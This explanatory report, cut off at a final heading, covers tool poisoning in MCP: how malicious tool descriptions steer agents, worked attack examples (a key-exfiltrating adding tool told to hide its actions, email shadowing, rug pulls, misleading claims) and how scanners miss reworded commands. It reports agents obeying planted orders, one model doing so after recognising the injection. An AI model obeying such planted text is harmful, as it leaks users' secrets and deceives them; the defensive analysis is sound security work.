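# Detecting malicious tool descriptions from their text, and why filters for explicit instructions miss attacks without overt commands

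## What a tool description does and how it can mislead an agent

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling external tools, which are programs that search the web, read files, send email or query a database. The agent can't see the code inside these programs, so it relies on tool descriptions, in which the tools' makers explain in ordinary language what each tool does and how to call it. A dishonest maker can therefore steer an agent through text alone. In response, security researchers have built text scanners that judge a tool from its name and description. Most of these look for signs that the description contains orders to the agent. A description can also mislead an agent without containing any orders, which leaves a scanner with much less evidence to use.

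Tool descriptions usually reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers now download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Anyone can publish a server that offers tools through MCP. One public directory listed more than 18,000 such servers after about a year, according to Huang, Huang and colleagues' *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026).

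### From the server to the model

The server offers the tools and runs them. The host is the application the user interacts with, such as a chat program or a code editor. It contains one or more clients, each connected to one server.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current standard, illustrates this exchange with a weather tool. The client asks the server for its list of tools. The server replies with an entry containing a name, a one-sentence description (the tool gets current weather information for a location) and an input schema, a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts. The schema has one required input, the location, with its own short description (a city name or zip code). The host places the entry in the model's context, the text from which the model works. When the user asks about New York, the model matches the request to the description and fills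 in the location, and the client sends the call. The server returns a temperature and a line about the clouds. The model thus uses text that the server wrote to choose both which tool to call and what to put in its inputs.

The standard recommends that a tool's name contain at most 128 characters, using only letters, digits and a few punctuation marks. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) point out in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* that the description, by contrast, is free text with no limit on length or content. They audited eleven frameworks, the software libraries on which developers build agents, along with OpenAI's API used without a framework. In every case, the description entered the model's context word for word, without any check. Descriptions of a tool's individual inputs reach the model the same way.

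Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the interface to its models builds a system prompt from the tool definitions. A system prompt is the standing text that sets out how the model should behave before the user has typed anything. A tool's description can therefore influence the agent from the start of the session, even if the agent never calls the tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) gave the name "line jumping" to attacks that a malicious server makes this way, before any of its tools has been called and so before any check on tool calls can apply.

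A tool's description can also change after installation. The standard allows a server to change its list of tools and notify the client to fetch the new one, so a scan at installation covers only the description the server sent at that time.

### Why users rarely see the text and models rely on it

The current standard recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before a call. None of these recommendations covers showing the user the tool's description. The key principles of the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), require the user's explicit consent before a host invokes any tool, but a user can consent to a call without seeing the text that led the model to propose it.

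Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients in November 2025 and looked at what users see. Some clients, including the coding assistant Cline, show tool descriptions on a settings page during setup but not once work begins. The approval dialogs in Cline and Claude Desktop contain every input of a call, but users have to scroll sideways to read long values. People who approve calls all day also stop reading the dialogs, a habit known as approval fatigue. Five of the seven clients ran no checks of their own on descriptions, and Cline and Gemini CLI ran only partial ones.

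An approval dialog defends against only some attacks. It can show the user that a call would send a private key to a stranger's server. But if the agent has picked a worse tool because of a false claim in the tool's description, the dialog shows an ordinary call with ordinary inputs.

Models rely on tool descriptions because their developers intend them to. Anthropic advises tool makers to write extremely detailed descriptions and calls this "by far the most important factor in tool performance". But a model cannot dependably tell who wrote the text in its context. The MCP project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) acknowledges that language models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has planted in content. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes generating descriptions from a tool's code, adds that attackers often make planted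 orders sound authoritative, and that the model then reads them as part of its system-level guidance.

The maintainers of MCP know that a server can describe its tools falsely. The standard tells clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are short labels such as "read-only", unless they come from a trusted server, and the 2025 principles extend this warning to descriptions of tool behaviour. The project's blog gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only but deletes the user's files anyway. It also notes that most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and draw no finer distinctions. A client can ignore annotations, but it is hard to see how it could fully follow the warning about descriptions, because without them the model has almost no basis for choosing a tool.

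Models vary widely in how often they follow poisoned descriptions. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models, using the same twelve setups for each. The attacks succeeded in 0.4% of valid trials with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and in 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. Nine of the twelve setups had success rates within three percentage points of one another, so nearly all of the deliberate resistance came from the model. One newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, yielded in only ten trials, but in four of them it identified the text as an injection and still made the harmful call. These figures measure obedience, because a trial counted as a success when the agent made a call that served the attacker, typically one that carried a planted secret or the attacker's address. A model that almost never obeys a planted order might still be influenced by a false claim about a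 tool's quality, which this experiment could not have detected.

### The disclosure that named tool poisoning

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes a model depart from what its user wants. On 1 April 2025, Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, an agent security company, described a form specific to tools, which they called tool poisoning. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers and accepts a side note as a third input. The tool's description begins by stating that it adds numbers. A block marked as important then instructs the agent to read a settings file and a private key from the user's computer and pass their contents as the side note. The block also instructs the agent not to mention this and to fill its reply with an explanation of how addition works.

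Beurer-Kellner and Fischer tried the tool in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read the files and sent them off. Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call, but the dialog hid part of the input, including the key. Seven months later, Huang and colleagues repeated nearly the same attack, and it again succeeded fully in Cursor. Three other clients, Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue, resisted it. Huang and colleagues attributed this to refusals by the underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

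In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. This time the adding tool's description contained an instruction to use the email tool to send all email to the attacker's address. The agent complied even when the user had named a different recipient, and the attack did not require the agent to call the adding tool. The disclosure calls this shadowing. It also describes the "rug pull", in which a server changes a description after the user has approved it, and recommends that clients store a digital fingerprint of each description to detect changes.

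Invariant Labs defined tool poisoning as malicious instructions inside a tool description. Later authors use the term for any attack that works through a tool's name, description or input fields, and the rest of this report does the same. A scanner built to the original definition looks for instructions, so it can catch every one and still miss a malicious description that contains none.

### Three grades of attack text

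Attack descriptions fall into three grades, according to how much a scanner can find in them. The adding tool and its email variant both contain an overt command, an explicit order to the agent that is unrelated to the tool's stated job. The adding tool, for example, orders the agent to read a private key, which has nothing to do with addition.

- **A command in well-known attack phrasing.** The order comes in wording that earlier attacks have made familiar, such as telling the agent to disregard its previous instructions.
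- **A reworded command.** The order is still there and still foreign to the tool's job, but the familiar phrasing has gone.
- **No overt command.** The description steers the agent by what it claims about the tool.

A tool description can mislead an agent without an overt command. As a harmless example, suppose an agent can choose between two tools that convert currencies. The first tool's description truthfully states that it uses yesterday's closing rates. The second's promises live rates and constant availability, although that tool also updates once a day and is often offline. An agent that wants a current rate will pick the second tool, and the user will get a stale figure. The false description contains no commands, doesn't mention files or secrets, and would be true of a better tool.

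Published work often uses only two categories. Ye and colleagues, for example, divide attacks into those with malicious instructions and those with misleading claims, and they assume that standard detectors can already catch the instructions. That assumption is safest for commands with well-known phrasing. Reworded commands are worth separating from these because experiments are needed to show whether standard detectors catch them too.

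Commands and claims are not always easy to tell apart. Honest descriptions are full of instructions, since Anthropic's guidance asks makers to state when an agent should and should not use a tool. Ye and colleagues give the real example of Context7 and exa-mcp-server, two public servers that look up programming documentation. The Exa tool's description strongly encourages the model to use it for any code-related task and praises its results in superlatives. The agent may then call the Exa tool even when the user has explicitly asked for Context7. Ye and colleagues class this as poisoning without overtly malicious instructions, but ordinary salesmanship would explain the wording just as well, and the encouragement concerns the tool's own job. The harm Ye and colleagues have in mind for this kind of attack is mostly diverted traffic and fees for paid services, though a tool that the agent prefers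 is also in a good position to do more serious harm.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

Ye and colleagues call poisoning "implicit" when it has no overtly malicious instructions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-ITP*, use the same word for attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. The tool's description, which is in the agent's context, induces the agent to misuse a more powerful, legitimate tool. In their example, the user asks to read a file, and the agent overwrites a sensitive file instead. This concerns Li and colleagues because a monitor for calls to suspicious tools would not detect any. But the poisoned description may still contain orders, and according to their abstract, it carries embedded instructions.

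The examples so far come out differently under the two definitions.

| Example | Implicit for Ye and colleagues? | Implicit for Li and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding tool that collects files through its side note | No | No |
| Adding tool that redirects another tool's email | No | Yes |
| Currency tool that overstates its accuracy | Yes | No |

A low detection rate for "implicit" poisoning can thus mean that a scanner missed either false claims or well-disguised orders. The phrase "attack without an overt command" avoids this ambiguity and matches the meaning used by Ye and colleagues.

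### Counting a scanner's errors

Suppose a scanner examines 100 tools, of which ten are malicious. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, with an overt command | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Malicious, without an overt command | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Benign | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All tools | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Recall is the share of malicious tools that the scanner flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. (Li and colleagues call recall the "malicious tool detection rate".) The false-negative rate is the share of malicious tools that it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign tools that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are malicious, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%. Attack success rate, by contrast, measures how often the agent does what the attacker wants, and involves no scanner.

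Recall depends on which attacks are in the test. This scanner catches every description with an overt command and none of the others, so it scores 80% when eight of the ten attacks contain an overt command. If only five did, it would score 50%.

Precision depends on how rare malicious tools are. If one tool in the hundred were malicious and the scanner caught it, a false-positive rate of 10% would produce about ten false alarms among the other 99. Precision would fall to roughly 9%, and someone would have to review about eleven flagged tools to find the malicious one.

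## How text scanners decide that a description is malicious

The hypothetical scanner in the last example caught every overt command and missed every false claim. How closely a real scanner follows that pattern depends on the cue it uses. Some published designs look for fixed phrases, similarity to past attacks, improbable word sequences, or disturbances in another model's output. Others use a language model to judge the description.

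Only some of these detectors were designed for tools. Those from Meta and Protect AI, along with DataSentinel and PromptArmor, were designed for prompts, web pages and emails, and researchers have since applied such detectors to tool descriptions. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious tools, concludes that text-based methods typically depend on explicit malicious instructions or suspicious cues in the description. Yuqi Jia and Neil Gong worked on both *ContextLeak* and DataSentinel, so the criticism covers some of their own work. The study places Cisco's MCP Scanner and Ant Group's MCPScan in a separate group of scanners that inspect code. Both do inspect code, but they also judge tools from their text, and this section covers only that part.

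### Pattern rules

Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, which had reached version 4.6.0 by June 2026, reads a tool's name, description and input schema from a running server or a saved file. It can check them with three engines, together or separately. These are a set of pattern rules, an LLM judge and Cisco's commercial detection service. Cisco wrote the rules in YARA, a notation malware analysts use to list strings or patterns and the conditions under which a match counts. Users can add their own rules. The scanner marks each tool safe or unsafe, and each engine reports a severity and the names of the threats it found. When Cisco launched the scanner, it described the rules as signature-based detection of known threats and gave no accuracy figures.

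The engines can flag the same tool as dangerous for different reasons. In Cisco's sample report on a tool that executes system commands, the pattern rules report system access and command injection, while the LLM judge reports prompt injection and tool poisoning. A rule that matches system access detects the tool's function, which is useful to know, but a legitimate tool for running commands would trigger it too.

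Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran an earlier version, 4.3.0, on 33 servers and quotes some of the rules. One of them, coercive_injection_generic, matches descriptions saying that "you" or the "user" must, should or need to call "this tool" or "this function". It matched a tool from Context7, the documentation server, because the tool's description tells the agent to call this function before another one. Cankurt judged this to be an ordinary note about the order of two steps.

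The quoted patterns are probably abridged. Cankurt gives another rule, meant to catch the theft of personal data, as only a list of words that includes "name", "email" and "address". A rule that simple would match a large share of tools, yet the scanner reported only two cases of tool poisoning among 433. One of the descriptions that supposedly triggered the coercion rule also lacks the wording that the quoted pattern requires. The quotations show what kind of cue the rules use, but not exactly what Cisco's rule files contain.

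Version 4.6.0 also includes a check with the opposite logic, which Cisco calls Prompt Defense and which runs by default. It uses patterns to look for defenses against twelve kinds of attack, including instruction override and data leakage, in tool descriptions and system prompts, and reports any that are missing. An honest one-line description is unlikely to contain any of these defenses, so a finding indicates that the text is poorly hardened but is weak evidence of malicious intent.

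*MCP-Shield*, a free scanner inspired by Invariant Labs' research, shows the method on a smaller scale. Few people seem to rely on it: version 1.0.4 had 11 downloads a week in July 2025. It reads the tools of every server in the user's configuration files and searches for five things:

- hidden instructions
- mentions of sensitive files
- attempts to change how another tool behaves
- references to other servers
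- inputs that could carry data out

Its documentation includes a sample report on five malicious tools. The first is almost identical to Invariant Labs' adding tool. The report rates it high risk and lists every match that counted against it: a phrase telling the agent to keep something from the user, a block marked as instructions, the location of a private key, and an optional text input called "notes".

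The report gives medium ratings to two very different tools. One offers a fact of the day, but its description contains instructions for the agent to redirect the user's WhatsApp messages to a stranger's number, with earlier chats attached. The other is a weather tool whose description is a single harmless sentence. It was flagged for optional inputs with names like "feedback" and "debug", which an attacker could use to collect data but an honest developer could also have added. In the sample, tools with matches of several kinds rate high and tools with matches of one kind rate medium, regardless of how much harm the text would do. The documentation also uses the WhatsApp tool to illustrate the check for references to other servers, but the report lists only hidden instructions for that tool. The report labels a tool with no matches "Verified and secure", although a lack of matches doesn't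 show that the tool is safe.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a list of phrases. Its developers train a small language model on texts that people or programs have labelled as attacks or as clean. The model then computes the probability of each label for a new text, and the user treats the text as an attack if its attack probability is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

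Meta published the first version of Prompt Guard in 2024 alongside its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta built it by fine-tuning mDeBERTa-v3-base, an existing multilingual model, and it has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* states that the classifier sorts text into three categories: benign, jailbreak and injection. A jailbreak openly tries to override a model's safety training or system prompt. An injection is an instruction in third-party data that a model carries out by mistake.

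The injection category fits a poisoned tool description well, because the description is third-party text and the agent should not follow out-of-place instructions in it. Meta has since dropped injection as a separate label. Prompt Guard 2 returns only "benign" or "malicious", which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* presents as a simplification. The new version is still meant to detect both kinds of attack, but developers can no longer see which kind it detected or apply a stricter threshold to injections alone.

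*Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, Meta's card for the smaller of the model's two current sizes, describes the training data. The benign examples come from open datasets of web text, user prompts and instructions to language models. The malicious examples come from open datasets of injections and jailbreaks, to which Meta added synthetic injections and attacks from its own attempts to defeat earlier versions. Meta also changed the training objective, adapting a method for recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data. In the card's usage example, the model labels as malicious an explicit command in familiar wording, a one-line order to ignore previous instructions.

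Users have some choice over the threshold. Mozilla.ai's software wrapper, described in *Prompt Guard*, picks the more probable label, so with two labels it flags a text when the malicious label's probability exceeds one half. Meta's headline figures use a threshold set to allow 1% false positives. At that threshold, Meta reports that the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5% of English jailbreaks, compared with 21.2% for the original Prompt Guard. Jailbreaks are mostly text that users type, so neither figure is strong evidence of how well the models detect malicious tool descriptions. Meta recommends training the model further on data from the application where it will be used.

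Prompt Guard can process at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the parts in parallel. Tool descriptions have no maximum length, so if a developer skips this step, the end of a long description may go unscanned.

Protect AI's classifier works the same way. The company fine-tuned it from Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3-base on public datasets, and the second version labels English text as injection or no injection. On 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data, Protect AI measured a recall of 99.7% and a precision of 91.6%. In the model card, the company advises against scanning system prompts because the classifier raises false alarms on them. This warning is relevant to tool descriptions, which share a style with system prompts because both explain what a model should do and when. Some providers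 also put tool descriptions inside the system prompt.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Such a model reads text token by token and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a text of N tokens t₁ to t_N, perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

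Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The mean negative natural logarithm is about 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model was roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If every token had a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity would be 1,000.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks, covers two filters of this type, which reject an input when its perplexity exceeds a threshold. This made sense for the attacks of the time, because some jailbreaks append a string of characters that an optimisation program has found by trial and error. The string looks like gibberish, and its perplexity is high.

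A perplexity filter scores how hard a text is for a language model to predict, regardless of the text's meaning or purpose. A poisoned tool description doesn't need gibberish, and a fluent order to read a private key can score about as low as a fluent remark about the weather. An honest description full of rare product names, abbreviations and code may even score higher than a smoothly written attack, so the filter could flag the honest description and pass the attack.

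### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection checks whether a text diverts a language model from its task. The detector gives the model a short task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret key, and places the text under test directly after it. The model should repeat the key if the text is clean data. If the model follows an instruction in the text instead, the key is missing from the output and the detector flags the text as contaminated.

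This test can miss an attack when an ordinary model follows both instructions, repeating the key and then obeying the attacker. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the detection model in alternating rounds. One round searches for injected text that makes the model carry out the attacker's task while still repeating the key. The next trains the model to omit the key when it reads such text and to repeat it when the text is clean. This deliberately makes the detection model easier to distract than the model it protects, which is safe because the detection model never carries out real tasks.

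This detector doesn't rely on a list of phrases, so in principle it can catch a reworded command as easily as a familiar one. But it flags a text only if the text stops the model from repeating the key. Many commands in tool descriptions may not do that, because they apply only under some condition. Invariant Labs' adding tool, for instance, tells the agent to read certain files before using the tool. A model asked only to repeat a key has no need to use the tool, so it could repeat the key correctly without disobeying the description. DataSentinel's training may make its model react anyway, but the design alone doesn't guarantee it.

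### LLM judges

A large language model can also classify the description. This is the most flexible approach because the model can compare the text with the tool's stated job and flag, for example, a mention of private keys in the description of an addition tool. The result depends heavily on what the designers ask the model to check.

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) place an off-the-shelf model between the agent and any outside data. They prompt the model to say whether the data contains a prompt injection and, if so, to copy out the injected text. The system then deletes that text and passes the rest to the agent. With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini as the detector, they report false-positive and false-negative rates below 1% on AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle tasks such as email and banking while attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return.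 Malicious instructions are harder to detect in a tool's own description, because some instructions to the agent belong there.

Users of *MCP-Shield* who supply an API key for Anthropic's Claude can also have Claude review each tool for hidden instructions, access to sensitive files, interference with other tools, data theft, and attempts to override the agent's normal behaviour. These five points are close to the categories of the pattern rules, so they steer Claude towards what the rules already look for. None of them covers whether the tool is as good or as accurate as its description promises. In the sample report, Claude gives all five tools the same risk level as the rules do, including the medium rating for the WhatsApp attack. It also explains each answer, which helps whoever has to decide about the tool.

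Ant Group's MCPScan mainly analyses a server's code, but it also uses a language model to label tools as malicious, suspect or safe from their metadata. The "suspect" label makes sense when a reviewer can look further into doubtful cases. It also complicates measurement, because recall and the false-positive rate both depend on whether "suspect" counts as a flag.

Cisco's scanner lets users choose which LLM judges the descriptions. Its documentation lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tested models, and the scanner also accepts a model running locally. Two people using the same version of the scanner can therefore get different verdicts on the same description, so a published test of the LLM engine is informative only if it names the model used.

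### Combined systems

The software security company Snyk now maintains Agent Scan, a scanner that Invariant Labs originally released as MCP-Scan. It finds the configuration files of agents on a computer, connects to the servers listed there and retrieves their tool descriptions. It runs local checks first, then sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk's online service for further analysis. Snyk's documentation doesn't explain how the service evaluates them. To read a local server's descriptions, the scanner has to start the server by running commands that a stranger may have written. Snyk asks users for consent before running each command and recommends scanning untrusted servers in an isolated environment.

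Older versions report numbered issues, which give more detail about the cues. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists three serious issues for tool descriptions: a prompt injection, a reference to a tool on another server, and instructions that interfere with the agent's course of action. A separate warning covers suspicious words such as "ignore", "crucial" and "important". Another reports that a description has changed since the last scan, as happens in a rug pull.

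The entry on interference sets out the principle that tools should be at the agent's disposal and "should not provide it with instructions". *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, similarly recommends removing imperative instructions from what a server sends. Such a rule would make scanning much easier, but it conflicts with Anthropic's advice to state when an agent should and should not use a tool. Scanners that enforce it will therefore flag descriptions written by tool makers who followed that advice.

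From version 0.6, Agent Scan reports scored risk indicators instead of issue codes, and Snyk plans to retire the older versions, according to the copy of its documentation in TypingMind's *Snyk Agent Scan*. Snyk's general command-line program has made the same switch, though the feature is still experimental there. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* describes the enterprise version, which scores different risks separately from 0 to 1,000 and by default raises an issue at 600 or more.

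Two of these scores concern the wording of descriptions. "Prompt injection in a tool" covers hidden instructions that an agent would process as commands. "Dangerous words" covers manipulative language that tries to influence the agent's decisions, a broader category than overt commands. A generous reading of it would include the Exa server's superlatives about its own search results. But a false claim in a flat tone, such as the currency tool's promise of live rates, would still contain little manipulative language to detect.

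Snyk also bases the overall score on information outside the description, including how popular a server is, whether it is an official product, who maintains it and what is known about the addresses it contacts. The enterprise version looks up local servers in a catalogue that Snyk assesses regularly, so the user doesn't have to start them and run unknown code. A local server that isn't in the catalogue gets no risk score. New and obscure servers are the most likely to be missing, and an attacker's server may well be both.

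MCP-Guard (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a research system, runs its detectors in three stages. The first uses pattern rules to catch obvious attacks quickly and with little computation. The second uses a classifier made by fine-tuning E5, a model that turns text into lists of numbers representing its meaning. In the third, an LLM judge weighs the earlier results and gives the final verdict. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of defences for MCP, cites MCP-Guard among the early attempts to protect the whole system instead of only filtering prompts. CASCADE, a later system, uses similar layered checks.

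MCP-Guard reports an accuracy of 96.01% for the fine-tuned classifier in its second stage, not for the complete system, measured on the designers' own test set. Accuracy is the share of all items, malicious and benign, that a detector labels correctly, so it can be high even when the detector misses a whole class of attack. For example, the invented scanner in the earlier table labelled 89 of 100 tools correctly but missed every attack without an overt command.

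The order of the stages also matters. A fast first filter saves time if it stops obvious attacks and passes everything else to the next stage. But if later stages examine only the descriptions that the first one flagged as suspicious, the system's recall can't exceed that of the first stage. Adding an LLM judge to a scanner therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will receive the difficult cases.

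### Two descriptions, nine scanners

Two descriptions from the previous section, the MCP standard's weather tool and Invariant Labs' adding tool, show how the designs differ in practice. The verdicts below are inferred from each design, and nobody has published them as one experiment. The sample report on a near-copy of the adding tool confirms *MCP-Shield*'s verdict on that tool.

| Scanner | Weather tool | Adding tool | What decides the verdict |
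|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's pattern rules | No match | Probable match | Orders and sensitive files in known wording |
| *MCP-Shield* | No match | High risk | Three kinds of match, including the name of an input |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Benign | Probably malicious | Resemblance to attacks in the training data |
| Protect AI's classifier | Probably no injection | Probably injection | Resemblance to attacks in the training data |
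| Perplexity filter | Passes | Passes | Both texts are fluent English |
| DataSentinel | Key repeated | Uncertain | Whether a conditional order disturbs the model |
| PromptArmor | No injection | Injection, then deletion of the order | The judge's reading of the text |
| MCPScan, metadata stage | Safe | Malicious | The judge's reading of the text |
| Agent Scan, older versions | No issue | Prompt injection and suspicious word | The order itself, and the label "important" |

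MCP-Guard should pass the first description and block the second, most likely with the pattern rules it applies first. Cisco's Prompt Defense check would differ, since it could report missing defences in both tools.

The adding tool is an easy test for the newer scanners because it is probably the best-known example of tool poisoning. The high rating *MCP-Shield* gave it shows only that the scanner recognises the case it was built around. The weather tool is also easy, because its description contains no instructions. Context7's description, whose legitimate use of "must" triggered Cisco's rule, is closer to what scanners encounter on public servers.

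## Tests of fixed rules on reworded commands

An attacker can reword the well-known command in Invariant Labs' adding tool. Three studies from 2026 tested fixed rules on such reworded commands, mixed with other attacks. The rules missed more than half of the attacks in each study, although some of those attacks were not in the text at all.

### A scanner with three checks

Shaikh and Montaruli, who found no check on tool descriptions in any of the agent frameworks they audited, also built the kind of check that a framework could add. Their scanner runs when a server registers its tools, before the agent starts work. It matches text patterns and uses no language model, so it adds almost no delay. It flags a description for any of three reasons:

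- an instruction pattern, meaning an imperative verb followed by the name of a tool or a web address
- encoded content in base64 or hexadecimal, two common ways of turning text into strings that people can't read at a glance
- a length of more than 500 characters

They ran the scanner on the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten servers. A scenario counted as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

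| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Benign descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded content | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The instruction pattern matched every scenario that the rules caught, including the two that exceeded the length limit. The encoding check found nothing because the encoded attacks use ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher that the check doesn't cover. The false-positive rate was 7.2%, mostly from descriptions that legitimately direct the agent to a neighbouring tool.

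### Which attacks got through

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the attack was outside the description, for example in a tool's output or in a document that the server supplied. A scanner that reads only descriptions cannot detect these attacks.

The other misses resulted from how the attacker expressed the order. Shaikh and Montaruli list orders phrased as policy statements, written in another language, built around a file path, or written in invisible characters, which reach the model but don't show on a screen. The affected attack classes include direct poisoning of the description, poisoning of input fields, and orders that apply only under some condition.

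The definition of the instruction pattern largely explains these misses. A policy statement can impose a duty on the agent without an imperative verb. An order about a file may contain a path where the pattern expects a tool name or an address. A list of English verbs won't match German or Chinese. These descriptions still contain overt commands, because anyone who knew the language could see that they tell the agent to do something unrelated to the tool's job.

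How much a missed attack matters depends on whether agents obey it. The scanner missed attacks of both kinds discussed here: orders in another language presented as compliance duties, and text hidden with invisible characters. When Shaikh and Montaruli ran the attacks against real agents, the compliance orders succeeded in 66.0% of trials, compared with 22.9% for all attacks together. The invisible characters never succeeded in 209 valid trials.

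### Why 20 of 45 is not a recall figure

Only 26 of the 45 scenarios target the tool's description. The other 19 belong to classes that work mainly through something else, such as a tool's annotations, inputs or results, so the scanner's detection rate of 20 out of 45, or 44.4%, is not its recall on poisoned descriptions.

Dividing 20 by 26 doesn't give the recall either, because some of the rejected scenarios seem to come from the other 19. Seven classes outside the 26, including annotation injection, are absent from the published list of misses, and each appears to have a single scenario. If the list is complete, the scanner rejected all seven, so it rejected at most 13 of the 26 description attacks, a recall of at most 50%. This ceiling is rough because four scenarios presented as attacks through other channels, such as streamed responses, actually put their text in a description.

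The 44.4% is also a rate per scenario, while the 7.2% is a rate per benign description. A scenario has about two descriptions on average and is flagged if any of them matches. If alarms were independent, the scanner would flag at least one of two benign descriptions about 14% of the time.

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote both the rules and the scenarios, so the test can't show how well the rules would detect someone else's attacks. An attacker who had read the rules would presumably evade them more often. Shaikh and Montaruli call description scanning a partial control that makes the most direct attacks harder. They recommend combining it with alerts for changed descriptions and checks on what tools return.

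### Cisco's rules on poisoned descriptions

In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) tested rules on attacks that came from other people. They ran the unmodified pattern rules from Cisco's MCP Scanner on 48 poisoned and 94 benign descriptions. The poisoned descriptions came from MCPTox, a research collection in which a tool's description gets the agent to misuse other, legitimate tools. The benign ones came from well-known developers such as Amazon and Microsoft, and from other prominent code repositories, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

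The rules flagged 10 of the 48 poisoned descriptions (20.8% recall) and 6 of the 94 benign ones (a 6.4% false-positive rate). Their accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 66.2% for a scanner that labels every description benign.

This is the cleanest of the three tests, because every attack was in the text that the rules examined. The attack text also differed from benign text in ways a program could detect. Three classifiers that Mattsson and colleagues trained on other descriptions from the same sources sorted all 142 correctly. However, the classifiers may partly have learned to tell the sources apart, because the poisoned descriptions all came from one collection and the benign ones from elsewhere. Mattsson and colleagues attribute the rules' poor result to descriptions that the rules had not been tuned for and in which context matters more than individual words.

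### Cisco's rules on tampered servers

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran a newer version of the scanner, 4.8.1, offline, using all ten bundled rule sets but not the LLM judge. The test came from a larger collection they built to study detectors based on a program's calls to the operating system. For this part, they added malicious changes to the source code of real third-party servers and let an agent use the servers.

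The test measured results per session, meaning one run of the agent on one task. A session counted as malicious only if the records confirmed that the attack had taken effect. The scanner flagged 116 of 731 malicious sessions, a recall of 15.9%, and 16.3% of the other 1,140 sessions. A flag was no evidence that a session was malicious, since malicious sessions made up 39% of all sessions and about 38% of the flagged ones.

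The low recall has two causes, and only one involves wording. Of the collection's 82 malicious test servers of this type, 52 differ from the benign original only in their behaviour. For example, some secretly log requests or read credential files during an otherwise ordinary call. All 52 list names, descriptions and input fields that are byte-for-byte identical to the original's, so no text scanner could catch them.

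The other 30 servers did change the listed text, but the rules had trouble with reworded commands. According to King and colleagues, Cisco's coercion rule matches only certain fixed phrases, and the scanner's patterns come from published work on tool poisoning. The test servers gave equally forceful orders in different words. Some presented an extra step as a compliance requirement, others as the way to get complete results. Such a rule can flag a harmless sentence, as one did in Context7's description, and still miss an order of the kind it was meant to catch.

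King and colleagues don't report how much of the shortfall each cause explains, and it can't be calculated from the totals. The 52 servers with unchanged text lower the overall recall, so recall on the reworded orders alone could be well above 15.9%. But some of the 116 detections may be accidental, because any rule that matched one of those 52 servers matched honest wording in a server whose code was malicious. Mattsson and colleagues' 20.8% is a better guide to how the rules handle commands in descriptions, though their sample was small.

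The 16.3% false-alarm rate has a similar problem. The 1,140 sessions counted as non-malicious include some in which the server was malicious but the agent never used the tampered tool. If the scanner correctly flagged a poisoned description in such a session, the flag still counted as a false alarm, so the true rate on non-malicious servers could be lower.

A direct test of rewording would scan each command twice, once in familiar phrasing and once in new words. None of the three studies did this, so it is not yet known how much rewording alone reduces recall. They do show that fixed rules perform badly on collections that contain many overt commands.

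### What a rules-only test leaves out

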